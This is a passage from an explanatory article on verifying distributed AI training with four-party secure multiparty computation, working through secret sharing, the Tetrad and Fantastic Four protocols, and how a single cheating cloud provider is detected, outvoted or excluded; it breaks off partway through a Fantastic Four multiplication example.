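# Checking distributed AI training with multiparty computation that tolerates one malicious party

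## What multiparty computation can check about a training run

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function together without revealing their inputs to one another. Research on MPC began in the 1980s and was mostly theoretical for most of its history. *Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) lists sugar beet auctions, wage statistics and financial fraud detection among the practical uses of MPC. A more recent use is training machine-learning models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, gives the example of hospitals with patient records, or banks with transaction histories, jointly training a model without revealing their raw data. According to the survey, MPC's large overhead has limited it to a narrow set of deployments.

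Most of these protocols are designed for privacy, but some also reveal when a participant has computed incorrectly. This makes them relevant to verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains why AI needs secrecy and verification together. Companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and states fear that rivals will find weak points in their industrial or military systems. Both therefore keep outsiders away from their computations, even when they would benefit from showing that they follow the rules.

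### An ordinary training run

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear functions in between. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. One training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the computer feeds a batch of examples through the network and compares the output with the right answers to get a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find how much the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. These values form the gradient. Then an optimiser, a fixed rule such as AdamW, uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times.

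Companies already spread such runs over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. It describes the usual method, data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on its own subset of the data and periodically synchronises with the other copies. In the classic version, the sites exchange gradients at every step. Newer methods often reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500.

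In DiLoCo, a method from Google, the training sites need to know little about one another. Each cluster, or "learner", trains alone for a fixed number of steps and subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. A second optimiser uses the average of these differences over all learners as a gradient to update the common model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version that does not wait for every learner. A central synchroniser merges the updates of the learners that are ready and leaves those of slower learners for later.

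In all these arrangements, each provider computes its own part in the clear and hands over a result. The others receive one number for each weight in the model, with no evidence of where the numbers came from. A provider could skip half its data, add data of its own, or move a few weights to the values it wants. Decoupled DiLoCo also weights each learner by the tokens and steps that the learner reports. The token count enters squared, so a learner that doubles its reported tokens quadruples its influence. This would be a flaw between companies that distrust one another, though it isn't one in a system built to survive broken hardware inside a single company.

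### Replacing the run instead of watching it

Most proposals for verifying AI leave the training run much as it is and add something that observes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Harack describes a scheme in which the developer's hardware produces commitments during the run. These are short values, such as hashes, that bind the developer to data without revealing it. A neutral data centre later uses them to confirm that the developer has handed over the true records.

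MPC replaces an ordinary training run, so it can't be attached to an existing one. The data owners split every training example into random-looking pieces and distribute them among the computing parties, which here are cloud providers. From then on, the providers hold only pieces of the examples, weights and gradients. They carry out the forward pass, backward pass and update jointly, multiplication by multiplication. No provider has its own shard of data or copy of the model, so none performs any part of the run alone and then reports the result.

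Parties to an MPC protocol exchange messages for every layer of every training step, whereas DiLoCo's learners communicate only once in many steps. The parties also cannot run at their own pace, as DiLoCo's learners can. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team modelled chips that each suffer one interruption a year, which on 150,000 chips means a failure every three and a half minutes. In the simulation with 2.4 million such chips, a single tightly coupled cluster did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for sixteen independent learners. Training under MPC brings back tight coupling, now between companies, so if one provider stalls during a multiplication, the others cannot complete it in the ordinary way.

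Multiparty computation is easily confused with the similarly named multiparty control of training runs, in which a run starts only once all the required parties have signed it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options for regulators, describes this scheme, which has no prototype. The scheme would let each party veto the start of a run but would not, by itself, check any of the arithmetic that follows.

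### Secret sharing, with numbers

The pieces come from a technique called secret sharing. Suppose a data owner wants to share the value 42 among four providers, using whole numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the last two digits of any result, so that 58 + 65 gives 23. The owner draws three numbers at random, say 17, 58 and 91, and picks the fourth so that the total ends in 42. The first three add up to 166, so the fourth must be 76, which brings the total to 242.

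If each provider received one piece, this would be plain additive secret sharing. Any three providers could pool their pieces and still learn nothing about the secret, since the fourth piece could be any number from 0 to 99. But if a provider lied about its piece, nobody could contradict it.

Replicated secret sharing fixes this by giving copies of each piece to several providers. In the four-party scheme that Dalskov and colleagues use, each provider gets every piece except the one with its own number. The table shows the result for 42 and for a second value, 7, which the owner split into 30, 65, 22 and 90.

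| Provider | Pieces of 42 | Pieces of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 91, 76 | 65, 22, 90 |
| 2 | 17, 91, 76 | 30, 22, 90 |
| 3 | 17, 58, 76 | 30, 65, 90 |
| 4 | 17, 58, 91 | 30, 65, 22 |

A single provider still learns nothing about the secret. Provider 1 knows that its three pieces of 42 add up to 25, but the missing piece could be anything, so the secret could be too. Any two providers together hold all four pieces and can read everything. The scheme gives up protection against groups of two or three so that three providers know each piece and can check one another on it.

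Providers can add two shared values without communicating. Each provider adds the pieces it has, position by position. The new pieces are 47, 23, 13 and 66, which sum to 149, and the last two digits are 49, the sum of 42 and 7. Providers can also multiply a shared value by a publicly known number without communicating. Cryptographers call a scheme with these properties linear.

Multiplying two shared values is harder. The product 42 × 7 is 294, which is 94 modulo 100. Multiplying position by position gives 10, 70, 2 and 40, which add up to 22 modulo 100. This sum omits the mixed terms. If x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄, then xy is the sum of all sixteen products xᵢyⱼ, and twelve of them combine pieces from different positions. Only providers 3 and 4 can compute x₁y₂, because provider 1 lacks every first piece and provider 2 lacks every second piece. To return the product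 to a form where each provider holds three of the four pieces, providers 3 and 4 must send something to the others, masked with fresh randomness so it reveals nothing. A network's layers consist mostly of such products, and computing them is the source of the communication between providers.

Providers can check each other's messages when they exchange values. Two providers know each value that has to be sent, so one can send the value and the other can send a second copy or a hash of it. Baum (2026), in *To Catch a Cheater*, explains that a corrupted message comes only from the cheating provider and so doesn't match the honest provider's message. Designers prefer to delay these comparisons and run them in one batch before the end. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026), in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, showed that in several published protocols, including Fantastic Four, this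 delay let a cheating provider extract private values before the others noticed. They also supplied a fix with a small overhead.

Real protocols work with larger numbers than 99. *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2022), a four-party protocol for training neural networks, computes with 64-bit whole numbers. Each such number is called a ring element, and the field measures communication in ring elements. *Tetrad* represents fractions in fixed-point form, with the last 13 bits holding the part after the point, so it stores 0.5 as 4,096 and cannot represent steps finer than 1/8,192. AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, whose precision varies with their size. The parties therefore run a fixed-point version of the training program, and the protocol gives assurance only about that version.

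### Who may cheat, and what happens then

Cryptographers classify dishonest parties by what they may do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it receives to try to learn more than it should. A malicious party, also called actively corrupt, may do anything, including sending false values, sending different values to different parties, or falling silent. Protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties are faster and useful for privacy, but they are no use to a verifier because they assume that every party follows the protocol, which is what the verifier wants to establish. Verification needs active security, meaning security against up to a stated number of malicious parties.

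The corruption threshold is the number of corrupt parties a protocol can tolerate. An honest majority means that fewer than half of the parties are corrupt, which allows for one cheat among three or four parties. Other protocols allow all parties but one to collude, but they are slower. Without an honest majority, some of the stronger guarantees below also cannot always be achieved, even in principle (Cohen and Lindell, 2017, *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*).

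Three parties would satisfy the threshold, but a fourth makes checking simpler. With three, only two parties hold each piece. Dalskov and colleagues point out that this is too little redundancy to keep a cheating party from tampering when the parties distribute the pieces of a product, so their three-party protocol needs extra authentication data. With four, two parties can always vouch for a value to a third.

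Detecting a cheating provider doesn't settle who ends up with the model. Suppose four providers have trained a model for three months, and provider 4 starts sending false values in the final hour. With only semi-honest security, the error enters the weights and nobody notices. Active security comes in three grades.

Under **security with abort**, the honest providers detect the mismatch and stop, but provider 4 can choose when this happens. It can wait until the parties open the finished weights, collect the piece it lacks, and then make the others' checks fail. The honest providers never accept an incorrect model, but they may end up with no model while provider 4 has the correct one.

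**Fairness** means that either every party gets the output or none does. In Koti and colleagues' protocol, each party first sends the others one bit recording whether the checks succeeded. The parties follow the majority, and only then release the missing pieces of the output. If provider 4 cheats in the final hour, it loses the model along with everyone else. Koti and colleagues argue that this gives a party reason to behave, since an abort wastes its own resources too. The argument holds for a provider that wants the model, but one that is content to see the project fail can still make it fail, and can do so again if the others restart.

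**Robustness**, or guaranteed output delivery, means that the honest providers receive the correct model whatever provider 4 does. Suppose provider 1 announces that it got conflicting values from providers 2 and 4. Either one of those two lied or provider 1 invented the conflict. The others cannot tell which, but since there is only one cheat, provider 3 must be honest. Everybody can then send their pieces to provider 3, which finishes the last hour alone.

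Dalskov and colleagues stress a drawback of this outcome, which is that provider 3, though honest, now sees all the training data and all the weights. The formal definition permits this because it requires secrecy only from the corrupt party. Customers who expected that no provider would see their data will probably object, and provider 3 may not want the responsibility. Dalskov and colleagues therefore also aim for private robustness, in which the honest parties get the correct output and no single party, honest or corrupt, sees the secrets. In their version, the parties exclude one of two suspects and continue with the remaining three.

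Robustness implies fairness, but not the reverse. None of the three grades guarantees that the cheater will be identified. A mismatch proves that someone cheated, and in the example it leaves three candidates. Dalskov and colleagues add a round of accusations that narrows these to at most two, including the cheater. That is enough to finish the run, but it may not be enough for a regulator or court that wants to assign blame.

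### The standard threat model

The four-party training protocols make mostly the same assumptions, with small variations. Koti and colleagues state their version concisely.

Most of the security depends on the assumption that at most one of the four servers is malicious. Two colluding servers hold all the pieces of the data and the weights, so they can read both. They can also confirm each other's false messages, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be correct. The cryptography cannot guarantee that any given four organisations will refrain from colluding, because that depends on their interests.

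The corruption is static, meaning the adversary picks its server before the protocol starts. The model covers a provider that behaves for three months and cheats in the final hour, because that provider counts as corrupt from the beginning. It does not cover an intruder who breaks into one provider in the first week and moves on to another in the second.

Each pair of servers has a private channel on which no third party can forge messages. The network is synchronous, meaning every message arrives within a known time, so the parties can treat a missing message as a deviation. Synchrony is a strong assumption for a run that spans several companies' data centres for months. A slow or faulty server looks the same as a malicious one, and under security with abort it also ends the run.

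The data owners are not among the servers. They share their data at the start, leave, and come back for the model. Even if the corrupt server colludes with any number of owners, the protocol still hides the data of the rest. It does not prevent the finished model from revealing information about its training data. Attackers can sometimes work out from a trained model whether a certain record was in the training set, and Koti and colleagues set such attacks aside as a separate problem. The protocol also does not check the quality of the inputs. Sharing falsified records breaks none of its rules, so the servers will train on them as they would on any other data.

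A verifier who is not one of the four parties also cannot easily rely on their checks. In MPC the parties convince one another, whereas in the usual description of verification, which Baker and colleagues borrow from computer security, a prover tries to convince a verifier. Afterwards the parties have a model and know that their checks succeeded, but four colluding providers could produce a plausible record of a run that never took place. An outside verifier must therefore either believe that at most one of the four is corrupt or operate one of the servers itself. Even with its own server, it still depends on two of the other three being honest.

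### Four claims about a run

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute are described accurately and have the required properties, and that there are no undeclared uses on known or hidden clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has a similar list: the quantity of compute, the training data, properties of the model, and negative claims (proof that certain operations did not take place). For a single training run, these requirements reduce to four claims.

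1. *The providers ran the agreed program.* The protocol addresses this directly: as long as at most one server is malicious, the parties either obtain what the fixed-point program computes or find out that someone cheated.
2. *They ran it on the agreed data.* The protocol ensures that the run used the data which the owners shared at the start, but only an additional mechanism can tie those to data that the owners committed to earlier.
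3. *The run took the stated amount of compute.* The parties fix the program in advance, so anyone can count its operations, and the protocol confirms that they carried out this program and no shorter one.
4. *Nobody trained anything else elsewhere.* The protocol cannot address this, because it has no view of any chip outside the run.

The third answer covers only the joint run, which is less than a regulator might assume. A rule that limits the number of operations in training refers to the ordinary program, and the protocol can support a statement about that number. It cannot show how many chips a provider owns or what those chips did outside the joint run.

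The fourth claim concerns those other chips. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one large run into smaller workloads on different cloud providers so that none of them crosses a reporting threshold. The low-communication methods that let companies train across sites make this easier, and it would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information about their customers. A developer could do this while taking part in a flawless four-party run. It could also keep training the jointly trained weights in private once the parties have opened them. To rule out both, a verifier has to account for the remaining compute by other means, such as the chip features, network taps and power meters that Baker and colleagues propose.

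## Tetrad: how four providers train together and catch one cheat

In the scheme that shared 42 and 7, all four providers did the same kind of work. In *Tetrad*, Koti and colleagues make the protocol more efficient by giving the providers, numbered P0 to P3, different jobs. P0 prepares random material before any data arrive. P1 and P2 run the network on the shared data. P3 is idle for most of the run, then checks the numbers that P1 and P2 sent each other.

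This division of labour depends on how the providers split a value. To share v, they draw three random numbers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, whose sum λ is the mask. The fourth piece is the masked value, m = v + λ. Subtracting the mask from m recovers v, but as before, each provider holds only three of the four pieces. The table shows who holds what for a = 3 and b = 5, which the providers multiply below. The example works modulo 16, keeping only the remainder after division by 16, so 19 becomes 3 and −10 becomes 6.

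| Provider | Pieces held | For a = 3 | For b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | 2, 7, 1 | 5, 3, 6 |
| P1 | m, λ₁, λ₃ | 13, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 6 |
| P2 | m, λ₂, λ₃ | 13, 7, 1 | 3, 3, 6 |
| P3 | m, λ₁, λ₂ | 13, 2, 7 | 3, 5, 3 |

P0 is the only provider without m. The mask doesn't depend on the data, so P0 can do nearly all its work in advance, in a phase called preprocessing. The online phase begins once the data arrive. Preprocessing suits training because the parties know beforehand every multiplication the program will require.

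The providers draw the masks without communicating. During setup, every pair of providers agrees on a secret key, as does every group of three and the group of four, so each provider ends up with seven keys. When P0, P1 and P3 need a common random number such as λ₁, each feeds their shared key and a counter into a pseudorandom function and gets the same result. P2 cannot predict the number because it lacks that key.

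Whoever supplies v then computes m and sends it to P1, P2 and P3, which compare hashes to check they received the same number. If no majority of them agrees, the fair variant of the protocol aborts and the robust variant continues with a default value.

### Joint-send: one value and one hash

Most messages in Tetrad use joint-send, a method for when two providers know a value that a third one needs. One of them sends the value and the other sends a hash of it, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different value. The recipient hashes the value it received and compares the two hashes. If at most one of the four providers cheats, at least one of the two senders is honest, so a false value always causes a mismatch.

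The hash adds almost no communication, because the second sender can hash all its values in order and send a single result at the end. For a million 64-bit ring elements, the first sender transmits 8 megabytes and the second transmits 32 bytes with SHA-256, which Koti and colleagues use. They therefore count a joint-send as one ring element per value.

### One multiplication, step by step

Since a = ma − λa and b = mb − λb, the product expands to

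ab = ma·mb − ma·λb − mb·λa + λa·λb

P1 and P2 both know ma and mb, so the first term is easy. The last term contains only masks, so the providers can deal with it in preprocessing. It breaks up into nine products of mask pieces. P0 can compute all nine, and the protocol assigns three to each of the other providers:

- P1: γ₁ = λa₁λb₃ + λa₃λb₁ + λa₃λb₃ = 12 + 5 + 6 = 23, which is 7
- P2: γ₂ = λa₂λb₃ + λa₃λb₂ + λa₂λb₂ = 42 + 3 + 21 = 66, which is 2
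- P3: γ₃ = λa₁λb₂ + λa₂λb₁ + λa₁λb₁ = 6 + 35 + 10 = 51, which is 3

Together they make 12, the same as 10 × 14 = 140 modulo 16.

P1 and P2 must not learn the product z, so they will compute z − r, where r is a random number that only P0 and P3 know. P0 and P3 first draw u₁ = 4 together with P1, and u₂ = 9 together with P2. They then set r = γ₃ − u₁ − u₂ = −10, which is 6 modulo 16. P1 and P2 now each hold one of two numbers that add up to γ₃ − r, though neither knows γ₃ or r. P0 and P3 also share r among all four providers, which takes one joint-send to P1.

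P0, P1 and P2 draw a number s = 11 that P3 doesn't know. P0 then sends P3 the value w = γ₁ + γ₂ + s = 20, which is 4 modulo 16 and which P3 will need for its check. If P0 left out s, P3 would learn something about the mask pieces it lacks.

In the online phase, P1 computes y₁, P2 computes y₂, and both compute y₃:

- y₁ = −λa₁·mb − λb₁·ma + γ₁ + u₁ = −6 − 65 + 7 + 4 = −60, which is 4
- y₂ = −λa₂·mb − λb₂·ma + γ₂ + u₂ = −21 − 39 + 2 + 9 = −49, which is 15
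- y₃ = −λa₃·mb − λb₃·ma = −3 − 78 = −81, which is 15

P1 sends its 4 to P2, and P2 sends its 15 to P1. Both then compute z − r = 4 + 15 + 15 + 13 × 3 = 73, which wraps around to 9. Adding r = 6 gives 15, the correct product of 3 and 5, but no provider holds both the 9 and the 6.

P1 and P2 now share the 9 under a fresh mask. Suppose the mask's pieces are 3, 1 and 4, which makes the masked value 1, and that P0 and P3 shared r with mask pieces 2, 8 and 0 and a masked value of 0. Each provider adds the pieces it has. The result is a sharing of z with mask pieces 5, 9 and 4 and masked value 1, so z is 1 − 18 = −17, which equals 15 modulo 16. The product has the same form as a and b, so it can be used directly in the next multiplication.

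Five ring elements have crossed the network, or 40 bytes in the real 64-bit protocol:

| Message | Route | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of r (2) | P0 to P1, with a hash from P3 | Preprocessing |
| w (4) | P0 to P3 | Preprocessing |
| y₁ (4) | P1 to P2 | Online |
| y₂ (15) | P2 to P1 | Online |
| z − r under its new mask (1) | P1 to P3, with a hash from P2 | Online, but can wait until the check |

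With fractions, the providers also have to cut off surplus digits after each multiplication, which Tetrad does without further communication.

### How P3 catches a false number

Joint-send cannot protect y₁ and y₂. Only P1 can compute y₁, so no other provider can confirm it with a hash. P3's check protects these two values instead.

P3 can work out y₁ + y₂ + s without seeing any of the three numbers. It knows ma and mb, the first two mask pieces of a and b, and both u₁ and u₂. The mask products that it cannot compute are in w. Its sum is

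−(2 + 7) × 3 − (5 + 3) × 13 + 4 + 9 + 4 = −114, which is 14

P1 and P2 compute the same number, since 4 + 15 + 11 = 30, which is 14 modulo 16. P3 sends both of them a hash of its result, and the hashes match.

If P1 sends 5 instead of 4, P2 obtains 10 for z − r, and the product comes out as 16, which is 0 modulo 16. P1 can get past the joint-send that follows by sending P3 the same false value that P2 obtained, which matches P2's hash. All four providers would then hold consistent pieces of a wrong product. But P2 also computes 5 + 15 + 11 = 31, which is 15 modulo 16, and this doesn't match the hash from P3, which is the hash of 14.

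P3 checks every multiplication, and an error of any size changes the number it compares. P1 cannot make two errors cancel out, because the providers hash the whole list of values rather than their total.

If P0 or P3 is the cheat, it can cause a false alarm by sending a wrong w or a wrong hash. The product is still correct, because neither value enters it and P1 and P2 are both honest. In the fair variant, a corrupt P0 or P3 can stop the run in this way but cannot falsify it.

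### Why a long dot product costs no more to send

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Each entry in the result is a dot product, a sum of d products a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d·b_d, and in a large network d runs into the thousands. With Tetrad, the providers send five ring elements per dot product regardless of d, whereas doing each multiplication separately would require 5d.

P1 and P2 save communication by adding their results before sending them. P1 computes its part of y₁ for every position, sums all d results, and adds a single u₁ to the total. P2 does the same with its part, so they exchange two totals instead of 2d numbers. The total needs only one r to hide the result and one w to prepare P3, which checks the total. The providers never need to hold shares of the individual products.

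Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only a million dot products, so the providers send 40 megabytes instead of 40 gigabytes. Their local arithmetic doesn't shrink in the same way. As Koti and colleagues write the protocol, P1 does eight local multiplications for each one in the ordinary program.

This is harder with three providers than with four, for whom plain addition is enough. *Trident* (Chaudhari, Rachuri and Suresh, 2019), the four-party protocol that Tetrad improves on, notes that in ABY3, a three-party framework by Mohassel and Rindal, a dot product takes as much communication as a single multiplication when the parties are semi-honest, but the communication grows with the length of the vectors when one party is malicious. *BLAZE* (Patra and Suresh, 2020) removed this growth from the online phase for three providers. *SWIFT* (Koti, Pancholi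 and colleagues, 2020) removed it from preprocessing as well, but needed a form of zero-knowledge proof whose overhead had to be spread over many operations.

Training also involves steps that are not dot products. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the providers need the sign of a number that none of them can see. They convert the number to shared bits and run the same kind of protocol modulo 2. For division, they use a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that P0 and P3 prepare and P1 and P2 evaluate. Koti and colleagues also change the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. They replace the exponentials with ReLUs, dividing the ReLU of each output by the sum of the ReLUs of all outputs. The protocol confirms that the providers ran this version, so a regulator who wanted to verify training with ordinary softmax would need a different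 program.

### Fairness: a vote before the weights are opened

In the protocol described so far, a mismatch only makes P2 stop. This is security with abort, and it can leave the honest providers disagreeing about whether the run has ended. The fair variant adds the one-bit vote before the opening. Each provider keeps an "aliveness" bit that starts at "continue" and changes to "abort" if a check fails.

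In the example of the false 5, only P2 has seen the mismatch. P0 and P3 have noticed nothing, and P1 will lie, so a simple count of the four votes would favour "continue" by three to one. Koti and colleagues describe the vote only briefly, as a majority decision, but they take the technique from *Trident*, where Chaudhari and colleagues give the missing step. P1, P2 and P3 first report to P0. If even one of them reports "abort", as P2 does here, P0 sends "abort" back to all three. They then compare P0's replies and follow the majority, so everyone stops.

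A corrupt P0 could send different replies to different providers, but the other three are then honest and reach the same decision when they compare replies. P0 could also suppress a real warning, but this would do no damage because P1 and P2 computed honestly and P0's joint-sends passed their checks before the online phase began.

If the providers vote to continue, they release the missing pieces. Each provider lacks one piece that the other three hold, and it accepts the version that at least two of them send. A cheat therefore cannot block the opening by withholding its pieces or sending false ones. The procedure takes a few extra messages at the end and adds no overhead to multiplications.

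### Robustness: finding someone to trust

To finish the run after an alarm, the providers must identify at least one provider that is certainly honest. The robust variant, Tetrad-R, makes two changes to allow this.

Joint-send includes a vote, which Koti and colleagues take from *SWIFT*. Suppose P1 sends P3 a value, P2 sends its hash, and they don't match. P3 sends a one-bit complaint to the other three, who tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If the majority upholds the complaint, P0 must be honest. If P0 were the cheat, the other three would be honest, so the value and hash would match and P0's single false vote would lose. Silence counts as a complaint, so a cheat cannot stall the vote by not answering.

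Koti and colleagues describe the outcome as a conflicting pair, meaning two providers whose statements contradict each other. One of the pair must be the cheat, so the other two providers are honest. Their written procedure needs only one honest provider, and it trusts the one that took no part in the message. With three providers, all of them take part, so the three-party version in *SWIFT* needs a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same thing, and a comparison of all three providers' hashes.

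The other change concerns w, which only P0 sends to P3. In the fair variant, a wrong w only causes an abort. In the robust variant, the providers respond to an alarm in the online phase by handing the computation to P0, since P0 takes no part in the online multiplications. A corrupt P0 could therefore send a wrong w, wait for the alarm, and receive the data. To prevent this, the providers test every w before the online phase starts.

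The test relies on w being the sum of two numbers that other providers know. In the example, suppose s = 11 is split into 5 and 6. P0 and P1 can both compute γ₁ + 5 = 12, and P0 and P2 can both compute γ₂ + 6 = 8. These add up to 20, which is 4 modulo 16, the value that P3 received. To test a million such equations together, the providers draw a random bit for each multiplication. They each add up their numbers for the multiplications that drew a 1, then check whether the first two totals add up to P3's total.

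If one w is wrong, its random bit determines whether the error enters the total. Of any two draws that differ only in that bit, at most one can give a total that fits, so a cheating P0 goes undetected with probability at most one half. Forty independent repetitions reduce this to less than one in a trillion. The check would still need repeating with larger random multipliers instead of bits, because some errors vanish too easily when the modulus is a power of two. For example, an error of 8 vanishes modulo 16 whenever the multiplier is even.

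In the first version of *Tetrad*, from June 2021, Koti and colleagues avoided the repetitions by working in a larger number system. They also offered a robust variant that needs no test. In this variant, P0 and P1 joint-send one half of w, and P0 and P2 joint-send the other, which raises the number of ring elements sent from five to six.

In the final version, the test adds about 3.5 kilobytes to a batch of 2²⁰ (about a million) multiplications, or 0.027 bits per multiplication. The multiplications themselves take 42 megabytes. The test adds the same 3.5 kilobytes to larger batches, so its share of the total falls as the batch grows. This overhead is calculated, since Koti and colleagues timed only the fair variant. The calculation assumes that nobody cheats. After an alarm in the online phase, the trusted provider finishes the work on unmasked data, so the data is no longer private from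 that provider.

### What each guarantee costs in communication

The next table compares Tetrad with its main predecessors, including a four-party protocol that Mazloom and colleagues published in 2020 for computations on very large datasets. It gives the number of ring elements needed for a dot product of length d, averaged over many operations and excluding those needed to cut off surplus digits. All but one of the figures come from the comparison in *Tetrad*.

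| Protocol | Providers | Busy online | Guarantee | Preprocessing | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABY3 | 3 | 3 | Abort | 12d | 9d |
| BLAZE | 3 | 2 | Fairness | 3d | 3 |
| SWIFT, three-party | 3 | 2 | Robustness | 3 | 3 |
| Mazloom and colleagues | 4 | 4 | Abort | 2 | 4 |
| Trident | 4 | 3 | Fairness | 3 | 3 |
| SWIFT, four-party | 4 | 2 | Robustness | 3 | 3 |
| Tetrad | 4 | 2 | Fairness | 2 | 3 |
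| Tetrad-R | 4 | 2 | Robustness | 2 | 3 |

The exception is BLAZE's preprocessing, which *Tetrad* lists as 3 and *SWIFT* lists as 3d. The higher figure fits better with Patra and Suresh, who claim length-independent communication only for the online phase.

A stronger guarantee doesn't require more communication in this table. ABY3 has the weakest guarantee and sends by far the most data. For d = 1,000, it sends 21,000 ring elements, or 168 kilobytes, while Tetrad-R sends 40 bytes. Much of that gap comes from better protocol design rather than the extra provider, since SWIFT sends only six elements with three providers. The fourth provider mainly makes the protocol simpler and saves one more element. However, someone has to find a fourth organisation to take part, and it might collude with the others.

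The number of busy providers affects speed as well as the bill, because customers pay cloud providers by the hour. Koti and colleagues could give the online work to the two machines with the fastest connection between them, whereas Trident had to include a third. SWIFT only runs neural networks that are already trained, so the robust training variant is new in Tetrad.

### When to run the checks

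These figures assume that the providers run each check once, at the end of a phase. This makes sense for a computation of a few minutes, but in a three-month run, P3's hash for the first day's work would arrive in the third month. If P1 had sent its false 5 on day one, every later step would have started from wrong weights.

Under the fair variant, everyone would lose three months of work. The robust variant would do better only in principle. In *SWIFT*, when a check fails, the providers send their inputs to the honest provider, which computes the whole function from the beginning. It cannot continue from the current weights because nobody knows when the error entered them. If the only check came at the end and failed, one provider would therefore have to repeat the entire run alone.

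Checking late causes practical problems even if no provider cheats. P1 would have to store one ring element for every dot product until P3 checked it, and P3 would then have to do three months of arithmetic at once. Hardware faults, which look the same as cheating, are also likely over months and thousands of chips. If P1 has a fault in the second week and P2 has one in the seventh, both are corrupt under the protocol's definitions, and the reasoning that identifies an honest provider no longer holds.

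Ordinary training runs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's state, so that they can restart after a crash. The four providers could complete all outstanding checks before accepting each checkpoint. This would change when the checks happen but not the arithmetic. With a checkpoint every six hours, a ninety-day run would have 360 rounds of checks. The vote inside joint-send takes two exchanges of messages per round. Over the slowest connection that Koti and colleagues measured (275 milliseconds between Australia and western Europe), these exchanges would add about three minutes to the whole run. P3 would work throughout the run instead of at the end, but its total work would stay the same.

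A cheat could then spoil at most six hours of work, and the honest providers could go back to the last accepted checkpoint. After a first failure, they could repeat the interval with fresh masks and treat only repeated failures as cheating. Dalskov and colleagues already divide their protocol into segments and run a check after each.

The providers wouldn't want to prepare and store three months of random preprocessing material in advance, but they could prepare it in batches, one checkpoint ahead. Koti and colleagues also describe an on-demand version that prepares the material alongside the online work. It still requires communicating five ring elements per multiplication, but it needs three providers active instead of two.

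In the fair variant, an abort also wastes the cheat's own resources, which deters cheating, but frequent checks weaken this deterrent. A saboteur has to waste three months of its own computing to ruin a run that is checked only at the end, whereas with checkpoints it loses only six hours each time and can cheat again in the next interval. Frequent checks also don't remove the privacy problem that Brüggemann and Schneider found in several protocols with delayed checks, since an attacker may need only one unchecked interval.

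### Detecting a cheat and naming it

When P2 gets 15 but P3's hash corresponds to 14, P2 can't identify the cheat because it knows only that it was honest itself. P1 may have sent a false number, P3 a false hash, or P0 a false w. P0, in turn, can't rule out that P2 invented the mismatch. Since one hash covers a long list of values, P2 also can't tell from the mismatch which multiplication was wrong. The fair variant aborts at this point.

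The robust variant learns more, though how much depends on which check failed:

| Failed check | What the providers can conclude |
|---|---|
| P3's check, or a joint-send among P1, P2 and P3 | P0 is honest, and the cheat is one of the other three |
| A joint-send in preprocessing | The provider outside the message is honest |
| The random test of w | P0 is the cheat |

In the last row, the culprit must be P0, because P0 computes each of the three totals together with one other provider, and the two must agree on it. If P0 were honest, every total that passed this comparison would be correct, and the three would fit together.

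Koti and colleagues add a way to identify any provider that cheats in preprocessing. All four providers reveal the keys they agreed on at setup, recompute the random material, and compare it with the messages they received. They then exclude the cheat and continue with three providers, using a more efficient protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules. Revealing the keys is safe at this stage because no data have entered the computation yet. It would not be safe in the online phase, when P3, for example, already holds m, λ₁ and λ₂ for every value and could use the revealed keys to get λ₃ and recover the data.

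Even in preprocessing, the method works only if the providers agree on which messages they exchanged. The revealed keys show which number P1 should have sent to P2, but if P1 says it sent that number and P2 says it received another, the keys don't show who is right. Koti and colleagues suggest using TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, for the connections between providers. TLS assures P2 that a message came from P1, but P2's record of the message proves nothing to anyone else, because P2 holds the same session keys and could have forged it. Digital signatures would solve this, because P2 could show the others a number that only P1 could have signed. A regulator who wants to penalise the cheat would need such signatures on the online messages too, and would still have to decide whether P1 lied or had a faulty chip.

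## Fantastic Four: finishing the run after a cheat is caught

When a check fails in the online phase of Tetrad's robust variant, one honest provider finishes the training in the clear, which the formal definitions permit. If the providers were rival laboratories, that one would then have the others' training data and the weights without having broken any rule, and the others could not undo the disclosure.

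Dalskov and colleagues add that one faulty machine can in effect force sensitive data on a provider that never agreed to hold it. In their protocol, Fantastic Four, the providers that remain after a fault finish the run on secret-shared data.

### Multiplying with four equal providers

All four providers do the same kind of work in Fantastic Four, and they prepare nothing in advance except keys. Take again the pieces of 42 (17, 58, 91 and 76) and of 7 (30, 65, 22 and 90), where each provider lacks the piece with its own number. Of the sixteen terms in the product 42 × 7, four combine pieces from the same position. Three providers know each of these, so these terms need no messages. The other twelve form six pairs, such as

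x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ = 17 × 65 + 58 × 30 = 2,845, which is 45 modulo 100

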